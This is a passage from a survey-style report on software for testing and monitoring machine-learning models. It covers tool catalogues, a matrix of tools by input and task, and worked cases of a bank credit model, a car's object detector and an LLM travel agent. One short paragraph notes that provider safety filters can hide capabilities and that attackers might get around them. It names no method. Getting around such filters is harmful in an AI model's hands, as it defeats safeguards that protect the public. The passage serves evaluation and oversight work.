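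"No tool" can stand for four different findings, each with its own remedy:

- No method exists. Nobody knows how to prove that a current language model never gives a certain kind of answer. This calls for research.
- A method exists without software. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box error diagnosis in deep neural networks*, surveyed 28 tools that show which inputs a network gets wrong. Twelve of them have no link to code, including GNNVis, the only one for graphs. This calls for programming.
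- The software no longer runs. Most of the robustness libraries that Owotogbe and colleagues examined had received no recent updates, and some may fail with current versions of PyTorch. This calls for maintenance.
- The search missed it. The survey by Fraternali and colleagues lists no tool for time series, but its search terms did not include time series. This calls for a better search.

### What the large catalogues record

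Several groups have collected hundreds of tools. The largest collection is the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Papademas and colleagues counted 938 entries on 17 July 2025, including 24 trust marks, which are labels for organisations or systems that meet set criteria. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with digital security or environmental impact.

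These counts depend on how the OECD selects and labels entries. Developers can submit tools, and the OECD also adds popular GitHub projects automatically. Its description gives the cutoff as the top 1% by stars and copies in one place and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT assigns some of the labels, which people then review. Papademas and colleagues used the labels unchanged. The OECD removes initiatives that nobody updates for two years. New or little-known tools may therefore be missing, and so may finished tools that still work.

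Some of the tools that the OECD lists don't evaluate machine learning systems. Entries from the summer of 2026 on its front page include a platform that gives Australian civil servants access to AI models, a set of Spanish language models and software that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The same page also lists evaluation tools, such as a framework for attacking AI systems and a benchmark for customer-service agents.

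The study by Ojewale and colleagues covers 390 tools. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 435, and *Technical AI Governance in Practice* as "over 400". All three mention interviews with 35 practitioners, so they almost certainly describe the same study. The higher numbers probably come from later versions of the list, which is online and open to contributions.

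Whichever total is right, most of the entries don't measure a model. The largest group, 184 tools, helps auditors choose and manage standards, and only 8% of that group includes code or data. Roughly 30% of the 390 tools are for analysing performance (116 according to the paper's text, 126 according to its table). Only about a dozen tools give auditors controlled access to a company's model or data. The researchers searched mainly in English, and a few trial searches on other engines, such as China's Baidu, added nothing. They think they probably missed non-Western tools.

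*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matrix. It sorts 226 tools by who uses them and which stage of a system's life they address, and finds few for company leaders, end users or the deployment stage. Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that someone had checked whether they were usable or effective, even with hypothetical case studies counted as evidence. The review excluded tools meant for a single type of model at one stage, such as verifiers for tree ensembles, so an empty cell in its matrix doesn't show that no tool exists.

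The table shows which of the five attributes each collection records, going by its published description.

| Collection | Tools | Model access | Model type | Input type | Task | Run-time support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD catalogue | 938 | no | no | no | no | only the life-cycle stage |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 390 | only whether auditors are internal or external | only broad targets, such as autonomous vehicles | no | no | only a "monitoring" subcategory |
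| Kuehnert and colleagues | 226 | no | no | no | no | only the life-cycle stage |
| *AI Ethics Tool Landscape* | about 40 | no | partly | yes | yes | only the project stage |
| Fraternali and colleagues | 28 | black box only | neural networks | yes | yes | no |

Only the two smallest collections record input type and task. The big catalogues can show that few people build tools for a given purpose, such as saving energy, but a bank can't use them to find out whether any tool works on its tabular data.

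The studies also report different findings about monitoring because they count different things. Papademas and colleagues found that trust marks concentrate on validation and on systems in operation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely absent, while Naveed and colleagues found 136 publications about it. Software for monitoring a model exists, but the public arrangements Papakonstantinou and colleagues mean, such as compulsory reporting of failures, are only beginning to appear.

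### The combined matrix

The next table combines the tools from all seven families and names at most three per cell. Platforms appear only where they help fill a cell. A question mark means the documentation suggests support, but the test may not suit the task.

| Input and task | Altered inputs | Proofs | Uncertainty | Failure rate | Monitors | Test harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the tools work* | before release | before release | in use, on single inputs | before release | in use, as marked | before release |
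| Tables, classification | ART, AURORA | α,β-CROWN, Veritas | MAPIE, probly | research code | SPROUT (single inputs), NannyML (batches) | not applicable |
| Tables, regression | AI Verify? | α,β-CROWN, VoTE | MAPIE, crepes | none | NannyML (batches) | not applicable |
| Images, classification | ART, NRTK | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT | Torch-Uncertainty, TorchCP | research code | SPROUT, SelfChecker (single inputs) | not applicable |
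| Images, object detection | ART, NRTK | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT | PUNCC | research code, for labels only | FAME (single inputs) | not applicable |
| Text, classification | TextAttack, Explabox | α,β-CROWN, on very small networks | Torch-Uncertainty, TorchCP | none | Evidently, Alibi Detect (batches) | lm-evaluation-harness |
| Text, generation | TextAttack, LLMart | none | UQLM, LM-Polygraph | HIP-LLM (research code) | TruLens (single inputs), Evidently (batches) | Inspect, HELM |
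| Text, multi-step tasks by agents | HAL | none | none | none | TruLens, DeepEval (single inputs) | Inspect, HAL |
| Time series, classification | Confiance.ai components | α,β-CROWN, NNV | Torch-Uncertainty | none | SafeML, Alibi Detect (batches) | not applicable |
| Time series, forecasting | Confiance.ai components | α,β-CROWN, NNV | GluonTS, for its own models | none | Alibi Detect (batches) | not applicable |
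| Graphs, classification | URET?, one graph library | NNV | TorchCP, probly | none | none | not applicable |
| Graphs, regression | none | NNV | MAPIE?, crepes? | none | none | not applicable |
| Sensor readings, control | CORE-RL (research code) | CORA, NNV | none | CORE-RL (research code) | SMARLA (single steps, prototype) | Meta-World, RLBench |

Not counting the harnesses, 14 of the 60 cells are empty. Seven of them are in the failure-rate column, where the other five cells contain only research code. Five of the empty cells are for graphs and three are for agents.

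A filled cell doesn't guarantee that a tool handles that combination, because most developers list the inputs and the tasks they support separately. A tool that supports tables and graphs, and classification and regression, fills four cells here even if nobody has ever used it for regression on graphs. For example, AI Verify's documentation covers regression, but its robustness test for tables is a boundary attack, which needs classes, and a regression model has none.

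Limited access to a model, or the model's type, can also rule out a tool listed in the matrix. SelfChecker and α,β-CROWN both need a network's weights, and Veritas works only on tree ensembles.

### Testing the suspected gaps

Most run-time monitors that judge single predictions support only classification, but a search in December 2026 found a method for regression on tables. NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* calls it Direct Loss Estimation. A second model learns from labelled data how large the first model's error tends to be on each kind of input, then predicts the errors on new inputs.

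Suppose a house-price model is wrong by 10,000 on average for flats and 30,000 for farms. If farms rise from 10% to 40% of the inputs, the expected error rises too:

before: 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 12,000

after: 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 30,000 = 18,000

The estimate needs no new sale prices, but it would miss concept drift, such as that caused by a housing market crash. The conformal toolkits MAPIE and crepes also give a range for each prediction, so regression on tabular data has run-time tools for both single inputs and batches.

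Some newer work offers methods without a general tool. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the squared error of models that process radio signals. A receiver already has a noisy measurement to compare with the model's output, so the method can subtract an estimate of the noise:

expected estimate = true error + true noise − estimated noise

The result is right on average only if the noise estimate is also right. A house-price model has no such measurement to compare with. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm designed to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs makes a model worse and to ignore harmless changes, which would address the main weakness of drift detectors. In tests on images and medical data, its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run, so it needs careful tuning.

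Drift detectors exist for time series, and GluonTS provides uncertainty estimates for the models it trains. It is less clear whether any released tool can estimate the error of a forecasting model that the tool did not train. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) presents a monitor for classifiers. Later papers extend it to forecasting, but the released code may not include those extensions. The search for such a tool was a single query of one paper archive, which is too little to conclude that none exists.

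The remaining suspected gaps have had no dedicated search, so the evidence for them comes only from the tools already in the matrix.

Graphs have some run-time support, since TorchCP and probly offer conformal prediction for them. However, conformal prediction assumes that examples are exchangeable, which may not be true when they are linked. The matrix has no monitor that compares new graphs with earlier ones.

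For object detection, the research code in the failure-rate column checks only whether the detector labels an object correctly, not whether it misses objects or puts them in the wrong place. Error-diagnosis tools can supply much of what is missing. Thirteen of the 28 tools in the survey by Fraternali and colleagues support object detection, and eight of those have a link to code. The tools attach extra information to each test image, such as an object's size or how much of it is hidden, and measure performance separately for each value. Some also sort the errors into types, such as duplicates and confusion with the background, and calculate how much the overall score would rise without each type.

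One of these tools, ODIN, lets users add their own labels and measures. A team could label its test images as clear, rain or fog, define a failure as a missed pedestrian within 30 metres, and get a failure rate for each condition. Weighting these rates by the operational profile gives the overall failure probability. Little therefore needs to be added, although somebody still has to label the images. Fraternali and colleagues found no tool that works out complex labels automatically, and several developers admit that their tools can't handle very large datasets.

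There seems to be no proof tool for large language models because no method exists for building one. A verifier needs the property it checks to be written as a condition on numbers, and nobody knows how to write "harmful answer" that way.

An ordinary evaluation harness can test a multi-agent system that accepts a request and returns a result, however many models it contains. The harness can measure how often the system succeeds, but it won't show which agent caused a failure or whether one agent's error led to errors in the others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* offers a method for estimating the reliability of such systems, but it would take a proper search to find out whether any reusable software does the same.

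### A credit model behind an interface

A bank buys a credit model from a vendor. The model is a tree ensemble that runs on the vendor's server. The bank sends an application and receives a probability of repayment, so it has grey-box access. It also has its own records of past loans.

Several tools can test the model the bank gets from its vendor. AURORA can check whether small, realistic changes to an application flip the decision. MAPIE can turn the model's probability into a set of possible answers, so that the bank can send doubtful cases to a person. NannyML can estimate accuracy on recent applications, and Evidently can show whether they differ from earlier ones. AI Verify can connect to the model's interface and compare error rates between groups of applicants. Veritas and VoTE could prove, for instance, that a higher income never lowers the score within a given range, but they need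 access to the model's trees, so the bank would have to ask the vendor to run these two tools.

One thing remains unevaluated, and more software won't help. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that a lender learns the outcome only for the loans it makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply. The bank accepts 600, of whom 30 default, and rejects 400, of whom 80 would have repaid:

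error the bank can see = 30 ÷ 600 = 5%

actual error = (30 + 80) ÷ 1,000 = 11%

Most of the tools above are limited by the same missing data. Only accepted applicants have labels, and NannyML and MAPIE both learn from labelled records. MAPIE's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of applicants the bank rejects, and AI Verify can't count how many rejected applicants were creditworthy.

The bank could lend to a random sample of the people the model would reject. If it lent to 20 and four repaid, the share of all rejected applicants who would repay could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If it lent to 200 and 40 repaid, that range would narrow to about 15–26%, but the bank would have made 160 bad loans.

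### A vehicle's object detector with open weights

A carmaker uses a published object detector. It can download the weights but not the training data.

Several tools can help evaluate the detector without its training data. NRTK can add haze, blur and water droplets to test images, and ART can attack the detector using its gradients. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT have both solved object-detection problems, so, depending on the size of the network, they may be able to prove that a small change to an image never makes the detector miss a given object. PyTorchFI can show what happens when the hardware flips a bit, although it was built mainly for classifiers. ODIN can break down the detector's errors by weather.

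For use on the road, PUNCC can put a margin around each predicted box. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more complete set of monitors for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The set has three checks in sequence:

1. Are the conditions among those that the designers planned for?
2. Does the image resemble the training data?
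3. Do the values inside the network look familiar?

The first two checks run before the detector, so the system can reject an image without waiting for a prediction. The third flags any image that produces internal values outside "boxes", which are ranges the monitor learned beforehand. This is fast enough for a moving vehicle and needs white-box access, which the carmaker has. The code is public, but a runway is a single large object in a known place. The carmaker would have to rebuild the monitors with its own street images because it lacks the original training data.

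Pedestrians that the detector never picks up remain the hardest problem. PUNCC only adds margins to boxes the detector has drawn, so it can't help with these pedestrians. FAME can't either, because it only tracks pedestrians the detector has already found. A second sensor, such as radar, would help more than another monitor of the same camera.

The detector is also only one part of the car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that monitors should cover the sensors, the surroundings, the flow of data and the model's delays as well as its predictions, and should check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For example, if the safety case assumes that the car stays out of snow, a monitor has to detect when it starts snowing. The tools in the matrix mostly check the inputs and outputs of a single model.

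### A language-model agent behind an interface

A travel company uses an agent that changes bookings. The underlying model belongs to another company, which offers it only through an online interface.

Inspect, Promptfoo and HAL can all test the agent before release, on a copy of the booking system. TruLens and DeepEval can score the agent's work while customers use it. The OECD catalogue also lists GovLLM, an open-source framework in which several small language models evaluate each response as it appears. All of these tools work with black-box access.

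Uncertainty toolkits help less with the agent than with a chatbot. UQLM's black-box scores compare repeated answers to the same request, and the company can't let the agent change a customer's flight ten times. The company could repeat the task on the copy of the booking system and act only if the runs match, but every request would then take several times as much computation.

There is also no tool for estimating how often the agent will fail in use. HIP-LLM doesn't cover agents that remember earlier tasks. The company could run its own tests, but it would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the provider's limits allow 200 tasks a day, the tests would take 15 days, and the company would have to start again if the model were updated in the meantime. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For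 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that rate limits can keep outside evaluators from collecting enough results to draw statistical conclusions.

It also warns that the provider's safety filters can hide what the model can do. This matters less to the travel company, which should test the model with its filters on because its customers will use it that way. But an attacker might find a way around the filters, so someone who wants to know whether the model could help build a weapon needs to test it without them, and only the provider can switch them off.

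### Empty cells and actual need

A cell may be empty because there is little need for a tool. In forecasting, for example, a company that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand can measure its error tomorrow, so it has little use for software that estimates the error without labels. A bank needs such estimates much more, because it may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan.

The empty cells in the failure-rate column have a similar explanation. A team with labelled results and an operational profile can calculate the failure rate in a spreadsheet, and no software package can supply the results or the profile. Many of these gaps would therefore matter little even if a thorough search confirmed them.

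The objection is weaker elsewhere, because people who do this work report unmet needs. The auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often adapted tools that didn't quite fit or wrote their own. One journalist described building almost every data-collection program from scratch and then struggling to keep the programs running. Several teams separately writing the same script is good evidence that a shared tool would be useful.

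A matrix can also miss a need that has no row. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners strongly supported 41 of them and, in their comments, added one that the researchers had not found in the literature, which was that an audit should cover components from outside suppliers. A matrix built on the five attributes would miss this requirement because none of them describes a supplier.

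Papademas and colleagues suggest that the real gaps exist because developers build what is easiest or most in demand, and because some problems need a different solution each time, which makes them hard to package as a library. This fits the crowded rows for tables and images, but it is an interpretation of the counts, and the researchers didn't ask any developers.

Naveed and colleagues report that academic papers on monitoring often assume that correct answers, or labels, will be available. Only 3% of these papers give a shortage of labels as a motivation, compared with 8% of company blogs and similar sources. Only five of the 136 publications in the review address monitoring of reinforcement-learning policies. The review excluded language models, so it can't show whether there is a similar gap for them.

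Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the market gives companies little reason to invest in testing, because buyers can't tell a carefully tested system from a well-advertised one and so won't pay extra for testing. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for independent certification, which would address this problem. Weak demand may explain why there are few tools overall, but not why there are so many more for images than for graphs.

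The lack of shared interfaces better explains that difference. Fraternali and colleagues found that error-diagnosis tools have no common structure, so developers have to rewrite even basic measures for each one. A new measure for images is then available only to users of one tool, and a developer who wants to support graphs has to start almost from scratch.
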